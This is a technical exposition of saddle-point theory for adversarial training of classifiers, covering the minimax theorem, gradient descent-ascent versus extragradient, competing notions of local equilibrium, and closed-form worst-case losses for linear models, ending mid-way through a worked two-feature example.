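# Computing approximate saddle points for the adversarial training of neural networks

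## The adversarial training objective and the convex-concave case

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model, most often an image classifier, resistant to inputs altered to make it fail. It fits the model to altered copies of the training data rather than the originals, with each copy changed within a fixed limit to raise the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its output is. Training becomes a game in which one player chooses the model's parameters to lower the loss and the other chooses the alterations to raise it. Classical optimisation theory gives conditions under which such a game has an equilibrium, called a saddle point, and algorithms that approach it at a known rate. Neural networks do not meet those conditions, so it is not at all obvious what kind of approximate solution a computer can find for them, or how much computation that would take.

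The altered inputs are called adversarial examples, a term that *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced. It reported that a well-chosen change to an image, too small for a person to notice, could alter a network's prediction almost arbitrarily. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including some with different numbers of layers or training sets. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed this to the largely linear behaviour of networks. In a linear function of thousands of pixels, thousands of tiny changes that all push the output in the same direction add up to a large change. They also trained networks on adversarial examples, which they generated with little computation. The weakness is still being studied, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*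 (2026) suggests.

### The objective

Take n training examples, each an input xᵢ with a label yᵢ, and write ℓ(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) for the loss of a model with parameters θ on example i. The perturbation set S contains the changes δ that the adversary may make to an input. Usually S is a ball of radius r in some norm; with the ℓ∞ norm, it allows every pixel to move by at most r. Adversarial training then minimises over θ the worst-case loss

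φ(θ) = (1/n) · Σᵢ max { ℓ(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) : δ ∈ S }.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this objective standard, though it uses an expectation over the data distribution instead of the average. The objective is useful because it defines the goal without reference to a particular attack. If φ(θ) is close to zero, no allowed perturbation does much damage to any training example, however the attacker searches for perturbations.

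The formula puts the maximum inside the sum, but the result would be the same if the adversary chose the whole list (δ₁, …, δₙ) at once to maximise the average loss. This is because each δᵢ appears in only one term of the sum, and the limit on δᵢ does not depend on the other perturbations. For fixed θ, the inner maximisation therefore splits into n independent problems, one for each example. Each has only as many variables as an input has pixels, and a computer can work on a batch of them in parallel. The outer problem does not split, because all the examples share θ.

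Mądry and colleagues try to solve the inner problem with projected gradient descent (PGD) on the negated loss, which is equivalent to projected gradient ascent on the loss.

1. Draw a batch of training examples and, for each, a starting perturbation δ uniformly at random from S.
2. With θ fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at xᵢ + δ. Keep only the sign of each coordinate, multiply by a step size α, and add the result to δ.
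3. Project δ back into S. For the ℓ∞ ball this means clipping every coordinate to the interval from −r to r.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at the perturbed inputs, average it over the batch, and take one descent step on θ. Then return to step 1.

On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, they used r = 0.3 with pixel values between 0 and 1, and 40 steps of size 0.01. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, they used r = 8 with pixel values between 0 and 255, and 7 steps of size 2. One update of θ therefore takes 41 gradient computations on MNIST and 8 on CIFAR10, compared with one in ordinary training. They saw no benefit from using several random starts per batch, since each example gets a new start the next time it is used. The fast gradient sign method takes only one step, of length r, but at large radii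 the networks they trained against it overfitted to its narrow range of perturbations and were not robust to PGD.

Step 5 treats the perturbations as constants, even though the adversary's choice of them depends on θ. Danskin's theorem, a classical result on differentiating a maximum, justifies this when the maximisation is exact and the loss is continuously differentiable.

Mądry and colleagues call the objective a saddle-point problem because it composes an inner maximisation with an outer minimisation. This usage is common but loose. Strictly, a saddle point is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. Minimising φ is a weaker requirement. The adversary moves second, and the solution is the θ with the lowest loss after the adversary's best response. The definition of φ does not ensure that this θ is still the best reply once the perturbations are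 fixed.

### When a saddle point exists

We write f(x, y) for the objective of a general game in which the minimiser chooses x and the maximiser chooses y. In adversarial training, x is θ and y is the list of perturbations, so x and y no longer denote an input and its label. Nearly all of what follows depends on a few properties of f.

A function f is convex if the line segment between any two points on its graph never lies below the graph: f(tx + (1 − t)x′) ≤ t·f(x) + (1 − t)·f(x′) for every t between 0 and 1. Any local minimum of a convex function is global. A function is concave if its negative is convex, and then any local maximum is global. A function is G-Lipschitz if its value changes by at most G times the distance moved, and L-smooth if its gradient is L-Lipschitz, which rules out kinks. The algorithms below access f only through a first-order oracle, which returns the value and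 gradient at a queried point, and their complexity is the number of queries. For a neural network, backpropagation serves as the oracle.

Moving second never hurts, so for any f at all

max over y of min over x of f(x, y) ≤ min over x of max over y of f(x, y).

The minimax theorem applies when x and y range over compact (closed and bounded) convex sets and f is continuous, convex in x for every y, and concave in y for every x. The two sides are then equal and a saddle point (x\*, y\*) exists, meaning that f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ f(x, y\*) for all x and y. The monograph *Convex Optimization* (2014) states the result in this form and credits it to Sion.

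Without concavity in y, a saddle point may not exist, even if f is convex in x. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) gives the example f(x, y) = (x − y)², which is convex in both x and y, with both players confined to the interval [−1, 1]. If the minimiser moves first, its best choice is x = 0, and it loses 1. If it moves second, it can match the maximiser's choice and lose nothing. Because these two values differ, the game has no saddle point.

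To measure how far a pair (x, y) is from a saddle point, one might compare f(x, y) with the value at the saddle point, but that comparison can come out at zero in the wrong places. The standard measure is the Nash gap, which both books call the duality gap:

gap(x, y) = max over y′ of f(x, y′) − min over x′ of f(x′, y).

Adding and subtracting f(x, y) shows that the gap is the sum of the most the maximiser could gain by changing y alone and the most the minimiser could gain by changing x alone. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a saddle point. If the gap is at most ε, neither player can gain more than ε alone. Let φ(x) be the maximum of f(x, y′) over y′, which is the quantity a user of adversarial training cares about. By the inequality above, the second term of the gap is at most the minimum of φ, so φ(x) is within gap(x, y) of that minimum. This bound does not require convexity,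 but it is not useful in a game without a saddle point, because the gap cannot fall below the difference between the values of the two orders of play. In the game (x − y)², every pair has a gap of at least 1.

### Gradient steps on f(x, y) = xy

Even where a saddle point exists, the obvious algorithm can miss it. In gradient descent-ascent (GDA) both players step at once, the minimiser down its own gradient and the maximiser up its own. Take f(x, y) = xy on the whole plane. For fixed y the function is linear in x, and the other way round, so it is both convex and concave in each variable, and its only saddle point is the origin. The gradient is y for the minimiser and x for the maximiser, and a round of GDA with step size η gives

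x⁺ = x − ηy,  y⁺ = y + ηx.

When we square the two updated coordinates and add them, the cross terms cancel, leaving (x⁺)² + (y⁺)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²). Every round therefore multiplies the distance from the origin by √(1 + η²). The distance always grows because each step is at right angles to the line from the origin to the current point. With η = 0.1, it grows by about half a percent per round, or a factor of about 145 after 1,000 rounds. A smaller fixed step slows the divergence but does not prevent it. *Revisiting Stochastic Extragradient* (2019) notes the same geometric divergence for bilinear games in general, where a matrix couples the two players' vectors.

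The extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, repairs this with one look ahead. Both players take a trial step, read the gradients at the trial point, and then apply those gradients from where they started. On xy the trial point is (x − ηy, y + ηx), and the actual update becomes

x⁺ = (1 − η²)x − ηy,  y⁺ = (1 − η²)y + ηx.

Each round now multiplies the squared distance by (1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴, which is below 1 for every η between 0 and 1. *A Tight and Unified Analysis of Gradient-Based Methods* (2019) gives a general formula for the eigenvalues of an extragradient step, which yields the same factor on xy. With η = 0.1, 1,000 rounds shrink the distance to about 0.7% of its starting value. The best step size is η = 1/√2, which removes about 13% of the distance per round. Each round needs two gradient queries per player instead of one.

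The proximal point method makes it clearer why looking ahead helps. It steps along the gradient at the point where the step will end, so it can't be run directly, because that point isn't known in advance. On xy, each step divides the distance to the saddle point by √(1 + η²), whereas GDA multiplies it by the same factor. Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *Convergence Rate of O(1/k) for Optimistic Gradient and Extra-gradient Methods*, analyse extragradient as an approximation to the proximal point method that uses the trial point in place of the unknown endpoint. The geometric convergence seen on xy also holds for bilinear games with a square, full-rank matrix; *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) traces that result to Korpelevich too.

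### Rates for averaged iterates

GDA can still find saddle points in such games, but one has to return the average of the points it visits instead of the last one. *Online Learning* runs GDA on (x − 5)(y − 5) in a box, with step size 1/√t in round t. The iterates circle the saddle point (5, 5) forever, while their running average converges to it.

The proof is short, and it shows where curvature comes in. Define the minimiser's regret as the amount by which its total loss over T rounds exceeds that of the best single x in hindsight, and the maximiser's regret likewise. Let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of the points played, and v the average of the values f(xₜ, yₜ). Then

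max over y of f(x̄, y) ≤ v + (maximiser's regret)/T,
min over x of f(x, ȳ) ≥ v − (minimiser's regret)/T.

The first line uses convexity in x, since the value at the average x̄ is at most the average of the values. The second similarly uses concavity in y. Subtracting the second from the first bounds the Nash gap of (x̄, ȳ) by the sum of the two regrets divided by T. If f is Lipschitz and the sets are compact, projected gradient steps keep each regret to order √T no matter what the opponent does, so the gap falls at the rate 1/√T. *Online Learning* proves the minimax theorem by letting T grow in this argument.

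For smooth f, extragradient converges at the faster rate of 1/T. Mokhtari and colleagues credit Nemirovski (2004) with this rate on compact sets and prove that it also holds without compactness. For the game (x − ½)(y − ½), with both players between −1 and 1 and starting from the origin, the constants in *Convex Optimization* give a gap of at most 3/√T for averaged GDA and 2/T for averaged extragradient. Guaranteeing a gap of 0.01 therefore takes 90,000 rounds with the first bound and 200 with the second.

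Averaging also improves extragradient's worst-case convergence rate. Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues (2020) proved in *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate* that the method's last iterate has a worst-case rate of 1/√T on smooth convex-concave problems, and that this rate is tight.

In the PGD training loop, the adversary takes many steps for each step of θ. This makes the loop less like GDA than like a variant in *Online Learning* in which the maximiser plays an exact best response in every round. The bound for that variant includes the minimiser's regret but not the maximiser's. It still requires convexity and concavity, as well as an exact solution of the inner problem, which a first-order oracle does not supply by itself.

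### Where a neural network departs from the theory

The perturbation set is a norm ball, which is compact and convex, as required. However, the loss of a neural network is neither convex in θ nor concave in δ, so both curvature assumptions fail.

A symmetry of the network shows that the loss need not be convex in θ. Swapping two hidden units, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, moves θ to a different point but leaves the function the network computes unchanged. Halfway between the two points, both units have identical weights, so the network effectively has one unit fewer. If θ is optimal and both units are necessary to reach the optimal loss, the loss is higher at the midpoint than at either end, which is impossible for a convex function. The averaging argument also fails in this example, because the average of two good parameter vectors can be a bad one.

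Experiments give quite direct evidence that the loss is not concave in δ. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points around the same image and found many separate local maxima, about as far apart as random points of the ball. Along the segment between two of these maxima, the loss fell below its value at both ends, which cannot happen with a concave function. The maxima had nearly equal loss values, over as many as 100,000 restarts per image, and they took this as a sign that first-order methods can handle the inner problem in practice. This is encouraging, but restarting one method many times gives little evidence about maxima that the method rarely reaches, and they acknowledge that isolated higher maxima may exist.

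## What counts as an approximate solution

Convexity and concavity guarantee a saddle point and also make several notions of a solution agree. Zhang, Poupart and Yu (2020) prove in *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* that in a convex-concave game, any interior pair at which both gradients vanish is a saddle point, and its x minimises the worst-case loss φ. For a neural network, an algorithm can satisfy one of these conditions and miss the others badly, so a claim to have "solved" adversarial training means little unless the reader knows which condition the author meant.

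The definitions below concern a game with an L-smooth function f(x, y), where x and y range over closed convex sets X and Y, respectively.

### Global saddle points and minimax points

The saddle point defined earlier, called global here to set it apart from the local version below, requires f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ f(x, y\*) for all x and y. A minimax point satisfies a weaker condition:

f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ max over y′ of f(x, y′) for all x in X and y in Y.

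The left-hand inequality is the same in both definitions and makes y\* a best response to x\*. The right-hand inequality is weaker for a minimax point, because f(x, y\*) never exceeds the maximum of f(x, y) over y. It requires only that x\* minimise φ. Every saddle point is therefore a minimax point. If X and Y are compact, a minimax point exists because φ is continuous and reaches its minimum.

A minimax point need not be a saddle point, even in the bilinear game f(x, y) = xy on the whole plane. Since φ(0) = 0 and φ is infinite everywhere else, (0, y) is a minimax point for every y, but only (0, 0) is a saddle point. At (0, 3), for example, the minimiser could lower f without limit by decreasing x. The distinction matters little to someone who wants a robust classifier, since the defender deploys only x\*. In a maximin point, the maximiser moves first. A pair is a global saddle point exactly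 when it is both a minimax point and a maximin point. Zhang and colleagues give the game x⁴/4 − x²/2 + xy, which has minimax points at (0, y) for every y and maximin points at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and therefore no global saddle point.

Both global notions are NP-hard to compute in general, so most of the literature looks for something local.

### Local versions

A local saddle point satisfies the saddle-point inequalities against nearby alternatives only. For some radius s > 0,

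f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ f(x, y\*) whenever ‖x − x\*‖ ≤ s and ‖y − y\*‖ ≤ s.

A function need not have any local saddle points. *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan, 2019) gives the example sin(x + y). Its second derivatives in x and y are equal everywhere, so any point where the gradient vanishes is either a local minimum in each variable or a local maximum in each. At any such point, one of the players can do better by moving slightly.

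Jin and his co-authors think the definition is wrong for machine learning in any case. It comes from games in which the players move simultaneously, whereas in adversarial training the adversary moves second. Their local minimax point keeps this order. A pair (x\*, y\*) qualifies if there are a radius ρ₀ > 0 and a function h, with h(ρ) → 0 as ρ → 0, such that for every positive ρ ≤ ρ₀

f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) ≤ max { f(x, y′) : ‖y′ − y\*‖ ≤ h(ρ) } whenever ‖x − x\*‖ ≤ ρ and ‖y − y\*‖ ≤ ρ.

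An equivalent form is easier to use. The point y\* must be a local maximiser of f(x\*, ·), and x\* must be a local minimiser of

g(x) = max { f(x, y) : ‖y − y\*‖ ≤ s }

for every sufficiently small s > 0. The adversary may respond to a change in x, but only with a small step. The function h allows that step to be much longer than the defender's, as long as both shrink to zero together.

In the game sin(x + y), every point on the line x + y = π/2 is a local minimax point. If x moves a little, y can move back by the same amount and restore the value to 1, so the defender gains nothing. When x and y are one-dimensional, second derivatives provide a test. Let a and b be the second derivatives of f in x and in y, and let c be the mixed second derivative. A point where the gradient vanishes is a local saddle point if a > 0 and b < 0, and a local minimax point if b < 0 and a − c²/b > 0. The extra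 term −c²/b is never negative, and measures how much the adversary's response adds to the curvature of the loss in x. For −x² + 5xy − y² at the origin, a = −2, b = −2 and c = 5, so a − c²/b = 10.5. The origin is therefore a local minimax point, but it is not a local saddle point because a is negative.

Every local saddle point is a local minimax point (take h = 0), but local minimax points may not exist, even on a compact domain. This is the biggest difference from ordinary minimisation, where a global minimum is always a local minimum. A global minimax point need not be a local one, because φ(x) is a maximum over all of Y, while g depends only on y near y\*. Zhang and colleagues show that global minimax points can fail to be local ones even when their gradient is zero. In the game x³y, the pair (0, 1) is a global minimax point with zero gradient, but it is not a local one because a slightly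 negative x makes the loss negative against every y near 1.

In *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020) keep the simultaneous form and add a tolerance. Their (ε, s)-local min-max equilibrium is a feasible pair with

f(x\*, y\*) < f(x, y\*) + ε for every x in X with ‖x − x\*‖ ≤ s,
f(x\*, y\*) > f(x\*, y) − ε for every y in Y with ‖y − y\*‖ ≤ s.

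In words, neither player can gain ε by moving at most s. (Their version also allows constraints that tie x and y together, which adversarial training does not need.)

The strength of this condition depends on both s and ε. If f is G-Lipschitz and s < ε/G, every feasible point satisfies it, because no move of length s changes f by as much as ε. If s is as large as the diameter of the sets, the condition describes an approximate global saddle point, which may not exist. For s < √(2ε/L) and compact sets, an equilibrium always exists. This threshold comes from the next definition.

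### First-order Nash points

Write p for the gradient of f in x at (x\*, y\*), and q for the gradient in y. The pair is a first-order Nash point if

p · (x − x\*) ≥ 0 for every x in X, and q · (y − y\*) ≤ 0 for every y in Y.

Inside the sets, this means that both gradients are zero. On the boundary, a gradient may be nonzero if the player's direction of improvement leads out of the set. The approximate version replaces the two zeros in the condition with −ε and ε and considers only alternatives at distance at most 1. Zhang and his co-authors prove that every local minimax point satisfies the exact condition. Every global saddle point is therefore a local saddle point, every local saddle point is a local minimax point, and every local minimax point is a first-order Nash point.

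First-order Nash points always exist on compact convex sets. Daskalakis and colleagues derive this from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, by which any continuous map from a compact convex set to itself leaves at least one point fixed.

1. Let F be one round of projected gradient descent-ascent with step size 1. It sends (x, y) to the pair consisting of the point of X nearest to x − p and the point of Y nearest to y + q, with both gradients taken at (x, y).
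2. The gradients are continuous, and so is projection onto a convex set. F is therefore a continuous map from X × Y to itself, and by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point (x\*, y\*).
3. At this point, x\* is the nearest point of X to x\* − p. That happens exactly when the vector −p forms no acute angle with any direction from x\* into X, which is the first inequality of the definition. The second follows in the same way.

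The argument gives no method for finding the point, and finding it is hard. The argument also requires X to be bounded. Network parameters are usually unbounded, so the result applies to adversarial training only if one restricts the weights to a ball or a box.

A short calculation now explains the threshold √(2ε/L). At a first-order Nash point, L-smoothness gives

f(x\*, y) ≤ f(x\*, y\*) + q · (y − y\*) + (L/2)‖y − y\*‖² ≤ f(x\*, y\*) + Ls²/2

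for every y within distance s, and Ls²/2 is below ε exactly when s < √(2ε/L). The same holds for x. In the other direction, an (ε, s)-equilibrium with s ≤ 1 is a first-order Nash point to accuracy ε/s + Ls/2. At the threshold this equals √(2Lε), so in that range the two notions differ only in how they measure accuracy. As s shrinks further the term ε/s takes over. By s = ε/G it has reached G, which bounds the gradient everywhere anyway.

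The first-order Nash condition is weak because the gradient can be zero at a minimum as well as at a maximum. The condition can therefore hold where the adversary has chosen the least harmful perturbation in its neighbourhood.

### Stationary points of the worst-case loss

The remaining definition requires x to be a stationary point of φ and places no condition on y. Kinks in φ make this difficult, and they occur even when f is smooth. The slope of φ can jump wherever two distant perturbations both attain the maximum, because the maximizer can switch from one to the other as x changes.

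These kinks all point the same way. Because f is L-smooth, adding (L/2)‖x‖² to f(x, y) makes it convex in x for every y. A maximum of convex functions is convex, so φ(x) + (L/2)‖x‖² is convex too. A function with this property is L-weakly convex. It has a subgradient at every interior point x, meaning a vector v with

φ(u) ≥ φ(x) + v · (u − x) − (L/2)‖u − x‖² for all u.

If y attains the maximum at x, then the gradient of f with respect to x at (x, y) is a subgradient of φ at x. If several y attain the maximum, every weighted average of their gradients is also a subgradient. A stationary point is an x at which zero is a subgradient of φ.

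The size of the smallest subgradient is a poor measure of how close x is to stationary. For the function |x| it is 1 at every point except the minimum, where it drops to 0, so an algorithm could come arbitrarily close to the minimum without any sign of progress. The standard remedy is the Moreau envelope, a smoothed copy of φ:

φ_λ(x) = min over u of φ(u) + ‖u − x‖²/(2λ), with 0 < λ < 1/L.

The condition on λ makes the quadratic penalty stronger than any downward curvature in φ, so the minimum is attained at a unique point x̂. The envelope is differentiable, with gradient (x − x̂)/λ. A point x is φ-stationary to accuracy ε if this gradient has norm at most ε. Then x lies within λε of x̂, and φ has a subgradient of norm at most ε at x̂. At x itself, φ may still have a large subgradient if x is near a kink. *Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Optimization with a Small Maximization Domain* (Ostrovskii,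 Barazandeh and Razaviyayn, 2021) uses this measure with the usual choice λ = 1/(2L).

A minimiser of φ is φ-stationary to any accuracy, so φ-stationary points always exist on compact sets. If f is concave in y, φ-stationary points are essentially the same as first-order Nash points, because a y with no direction of ascent is then a global maximiser, which makes p a subgradient of φ. If f is not concave in y, neither notion implies the other.

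### All the definitions on one game

Ostrovskii and colleagues give a small game that separates most of these notions:

f(x, y) = xy − y³/3, with x any real number and y in [−2, 2].

For a fixed x between 0 and 4, the derivative in y is x − y², so there is a local maximum at y = √x, with value (2/3)x^(3/2). The only other candidate for the maximum is the end point y = −2, with value 8/3 − 2x, and φ(x) is the larger of the two values. The first rises with x and the second falls, and both equal 2/3 at x = 1. For negative x, the maximum is at y = −2 and φ is larger than 8/3. Above x = 4, the maximum is at the other end point and φ keeps rising. The minimum of φ is therefore 2/3, at x = 1, and the minimax points are (1, 1) and (1, −2).

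If the maximiser moves first and chooses any y other than 0, f is a sloping line in x and the minimiser can decrease f without limit. The maximiser's best choice is therefore y = 0, which yields 0. This max-min value is below the min-max value of 2/3, so there is no global saddle point. The smallest Nash gap of any pair is 2/3, at (1, 0).

At a first-order Nash point, the derivative in x must be zero, so y = 0. Since this value is inside [−2, 2], the derivative in y must also be zero, so x = 0. The only first-order Nash point is therefore (0, 0). It is not a local saddle point or a local minimax point, because f(0, y) = −y³/3 increases as y becomes negative. Every local saddle point and local minimax point satisfies the first-order condition, so the game has neither.

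| Notion | Always exists on compact convex sets? | In the game xy − y³/3 |
|---|---|---|
| Global saddle point | No | None |
| Minimax point | Yes | (1, 1) and (1, −2) |
| Local saddle point | No | None |
| Local minimax point | No | None |
| (ε, s)-local min-max equilibrium | If s < √(2ε/L) | (0, 0) if s³ < 3ε, among others |
| First-order Nash point | Yes | (0, 0) |
| φ-stationary point | Yes | x = 1 |

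At the first-order Nash point (0, 0), the loss f is 0, but the worst-case loss φ(0) is 8/3, four times its minimum. The tolerance ε in the (ε, s) definition does not measure this gap. The adversary gains s³/3 by moving s to the left, so with ε = 0.01 the point satisfies the definition for every s up to about 0.31, although the perturbation that causes the worst-case loss is at distance 2.

The gradient of the Moreau envelope is a better measure of stationarity. At x = 1 the subgradients of φ fill the interval from −2 to 1, which contains 0. At x = 1.01 the slope of φ is still about 1, but with λ = 0.1 the nearby point x̂ is exactly 1 and the gradient of the envelope is only 0.1. At x = 0 the envelope's gradient is −2, so the first-order Nash point is far from φ-stationary.

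The absence of local saddle points depends on x being unbounded. If x must lie in [0, 3], the corner (3, −2) becomes a local saddle point, because increasing x would lower the loss but the constraint prevents it. Its worst-case loss is about 3.46, more than five times the minimum. The pair (3, −√3) also becomes a first-order Nash point, with the adversary at a local minimum of the loss. Ostrovskii and his co-authors say that their conclusions still hold on [0, 4], but this is not quite right, because (4, −2) is then a second first-order Nash point.

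### The dispute over the right target

The argument for φ is that the defender publishes a classifier before attackers study it, and φ measures the damage they can then do. Jin and colleagues therefore argue that adversarial training is a sequential game and that a solution has to respect the order of moves. Ostrovskii and colleagues agree, and add that in most applications the practical goal is to minimise φ rather than to find an equilibrium. Their example supports this, because its only first-order Nash point has a poor worst-case loss.

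The argument for first-order Nash points is that one can check whether a pair (x, y) qualifies with one call to the first-order oracle and one projection for each player. By contrast, evaluating φ at a single x requires finding the global maximum of a non-concave function, which is NP-hard in general. Zhang and colleagues point out that settling for a local maximum does not solve the problem cleanly, because the condition for x to be optimal changes with y.

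*STay-ON-the-Ridge*, by Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues (2022), chooses the simultaneous game, citing the guaranteed existence of local min-max equilibria when s is small. It also describes the simultaneous game as harder than the sequential game, since any equilibrium of it solves the sequential game too. That holds for global saddle points but not for the local equilibria the paper computes, as the point (0, 0) above shows, so this second reason gives a defender no assurance about φ.

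The gap between the two targets affects training. Suppose the attacker in the game xy − y³/3 always starts at y = 0 and climbs in small steps. For a positive x, it reaches √x and never gets to −2. The defender's gradient is then √x, which is positive, so the defender lowers x and the recorded loss falls to 0. But as x falls from 1 to 0, the true worst-case loss rises from 2/3 to 8/3. If the attacker instead starts at a uniformly random y, as in the PGD loop, it sometimes reaches −2, and the defender's average step is zero at x ≈ 0.69, where φ is about 1.29. If the attacker tries two random starts per step and keeps the one that ends with the higher loss, the defender's average step points towards x = 1 from both sides.

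The strength of the inner search determines which kind of solution training approaches, at least in this game, where the two local maxima at x = 0.5 are about 0.24 and 1.67. This may well matter less for image classifiers, because Mądry and colleagues found nearly equal maxima on them.

Researchers have tried to avoid this choice in other ways. Greedy adversarial equilibria restrict the attacker's search to what an efficient algorithm could do. *On Tractable Φ-Equilibria in Non-Concave Games* (Cai, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2024) drops the requirement that a solution be a single pair and studies probability distributions over the joint choices of all players. Such a distribution is a Φ-equilibrium if no player can gain, on average, by applying any rule from a fixed collection Φ to its own part of the draw (this Φ is unrelated to the worst-case loss). When Φ contains certain families of changes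 of size at most s, the paper gives efficient algorithms for accuracies ε of order s² or larger, the range in which local equilibria amount to first-order conditions. This approach has two serious limitations for adversarial training. The guarantee covers only small changes, and the distribution may correlate the perturbation with the classifier in a way that a real attacker need not follow.

Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) favor φ in *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex–nonconcave minimax problems*, the most recent work on the question. Their leading example is adversarial training with one perturbation shared by all training inputs. They cite Chen and Kelley (2026) for the objection that stationarity in the game does not address the worst-case response to x. Their own stationarity condition is stricter than the one based on the Moreau envelope, because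 it requires a small subgradient at x itself instead of at a nearby point. In the game above, for any ε below 1, only x = 1 satisfies it.

Luo and colleagues' target requires a global maximisation, which they approximate by drawing N perturbations from Y and taking the largest loss among them. If every point of Y lies within β of a sample, this underestimates φ by an amount proportional to β. They reduce the error to order β² by adding, at each sample, the guaranteed gain from one projected gradient step. In tests on a toy problem and on robust logistic regression with two small data sets, their method had lower average robust test losses than plain sampling.

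This is practical when y has few dimensions. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so placing a sample within r/2 of every point of an ℓ∞ ball of radius r takes at least 2^3072 samples, a number with more than 900 digits.

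## Linear classifiers, where a saddle point can be computed

For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the worst perturbation, so there is no need to search the perturbation set. The resulting training objective is convex, and a saddle point exists whenever the objective attains its minimum, even though the loss is not concave in the perturbation. Linear classifiers are much simpler than neural networks, but they are still worth studying because training can fail to converge even when it finds the exact worst perturbation in every round.

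### The worst-case loss in closed form

As before, x is an input and y is its label, which here is either 1 or −1. A linear classifier has one weight wⱼ for each feature, and the vector of weights w takes the place of θ. The classifier predicts the sign of w·x. Its margin on an example is y w·x, which is positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−y w·x)), falls as the margin rises.

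Suppose the adversary may change each coordinate by at most r. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y w·δ, which is a sum of terms y wⱼδⱼ, one per coordinate. The adversary can minimise each term separately. The lowest value of term j is −r|wⱼ|, reached at δⱼ = −y r sign(wⱼ). The same δ maximises the loss, since the loss depends on δ only through the margin. Write ‖w‖₁ for the sum of the |wⱼ|. The worst-case margin is then y w·x − r‖w‖₁, and

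φ(w) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ln(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ + r‖w‖₁)).

Other norms change only the last term. For a Euclidean ball of radius r, the term becomes r‖w‖₂. *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019) covers this case.

The exponent is a linear function of w plus r‖w‖₁, so it is convex in w. The function ln(1 + eᶻ) is convex and increasing in z, and applying such a function to a convex one gives a convex function. Hence φ is convex.

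For fixed w, the loss is ln(1 + eᶻ) with z linear in δ, so it is convex in δ, but the minimax theorem requires concavity. The logistic loss on an example always rises as the margin falls, unlike (x − y)², which rises on both sides of its minimum and has no saddle point.

### From a zero subgradient to a saddle point

Suppose φ attains its minimum at w\*. Since φ is convex, zero is a subgradient of φ at w\*. The following steps use this to construct a strategy for the adversary.

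1. Let aᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(yᵢ w\*·xᵢ − r‖w\*‖₁)). This is the steepness of the logistic loss at the worst-case margin of example i, and it is always positive. The subgradients of ‖w‖₁ at w\* are the vectors s with sⱼ = sign(wⱼ\*) where wⱼ\* is nonzero, and any sⱼ between −1 and 1 where wⱼ\* is zero.
2. A subgradient of φ may use a different s for each example. Replacing them all by their average, weighted by the aᵢ, leaves the total unchanged, and the average is again a subgradient of ‖w‖₁. So there is a single s with Σᵢ aᵢ(yᵢxᵢ − r s) = 0.
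3. Let the adversary play δᵢ = −yᵢ r s on every example. This is allowed, because no coordinate of s exceeds 1 in size. Since s·w\* = ‖w\*‖₁, it lowers every margin by the full r‖w\*‖₁, and the adversary can't do better against w\*.
4. Now hold these perturbations fixed. The average loss becomes (1/n) · Σᵢ ln(1 + exp(−w·(yᵢxᵢ − r s))), a smooth convex function of w. Its gradient at w\* is −(1/n) · Σᵢ aᵢ(yᵢxᵢ − r s), which is zero by step 2. So w\* is the minimiser's best reply.

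The pair is therefore a saddle point. The vector s fully determines the adversary's strategy, which is to shift every input of class 1 by −r s and every input of class −1 by r s. If wⱼ\* = 0, step 2 makes r sⱼ equal to the weighted average of yᵢxᵢⱼ. The adversary then shifts feature j just far enough to bring this average to zero, so the minimiser can't reduce the loss by using that feature.

The proof still works if the weights must lie in a Euclidean ball, or if the objective includes a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖₂². Either change adds the same term to the optimality conditions in steps 2 and 4 and guarantees that the minimum exists.

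Without a limit or a penalty, whether a saddle point exists depends on r. Let γ be the largest possible minimum margin on the training set when ‖w‖₁ = 1. If r < γ, some w has a positive worst-case margin on every example. Scaling up this w brings φ arbitrarily close to zero, but φ never reaches zero, so there is no saddle point. If r > γ, every w has a worst-case margin of at most −(r − γ)‖w‖₁ on some example, so φ(w) is at least (r − γ)‖w‖₁/n. Since φ grows without bound as ‖w‖₁ grows, the minimum exists.

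Li, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Inductive Bias of Gradient Descent based Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, prove the same division for the exponential loss exp(−y w·x). They add that for r > γ the problem is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the norm of w, which for this perturbation set is ‖w‖₁. Such penalties are known for setting weights to exactly zero. Oddly, the division means that the unrestricted game has a saddle point when the adversary can defeat every linear classifier on at least one training example, and has none when some classifier withstands every perturbation.

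### An example with two features

Suppose the training data are the input (2, 0.5) with label 1 and the input (−2, −0.5) with label −1. Let r = 1, and let w have Euclidean norm at most 1. Both examples have yx = (2, 0.5), so they can be treated as one example. If fixed perturbations shift yx to a vector v, the best classifier is the unit vector in the direction of v.

Suppose the two players alternate. The defender trains on the clean data, the adversary responds with the worst perturbation, the defender retrains fully on the perturbed data, and so on.

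| Round | Classifier w | Worst-case loss φ(w) | yx after the adversary's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.97, 0.24) | 0.356 | (1, −0.5) |
| 1 | (0.89, −0.45) | 0.588 | (1, 1.5) |
| 2 | (0.55, 0.83) | 0.626 | (1, −0.5) |
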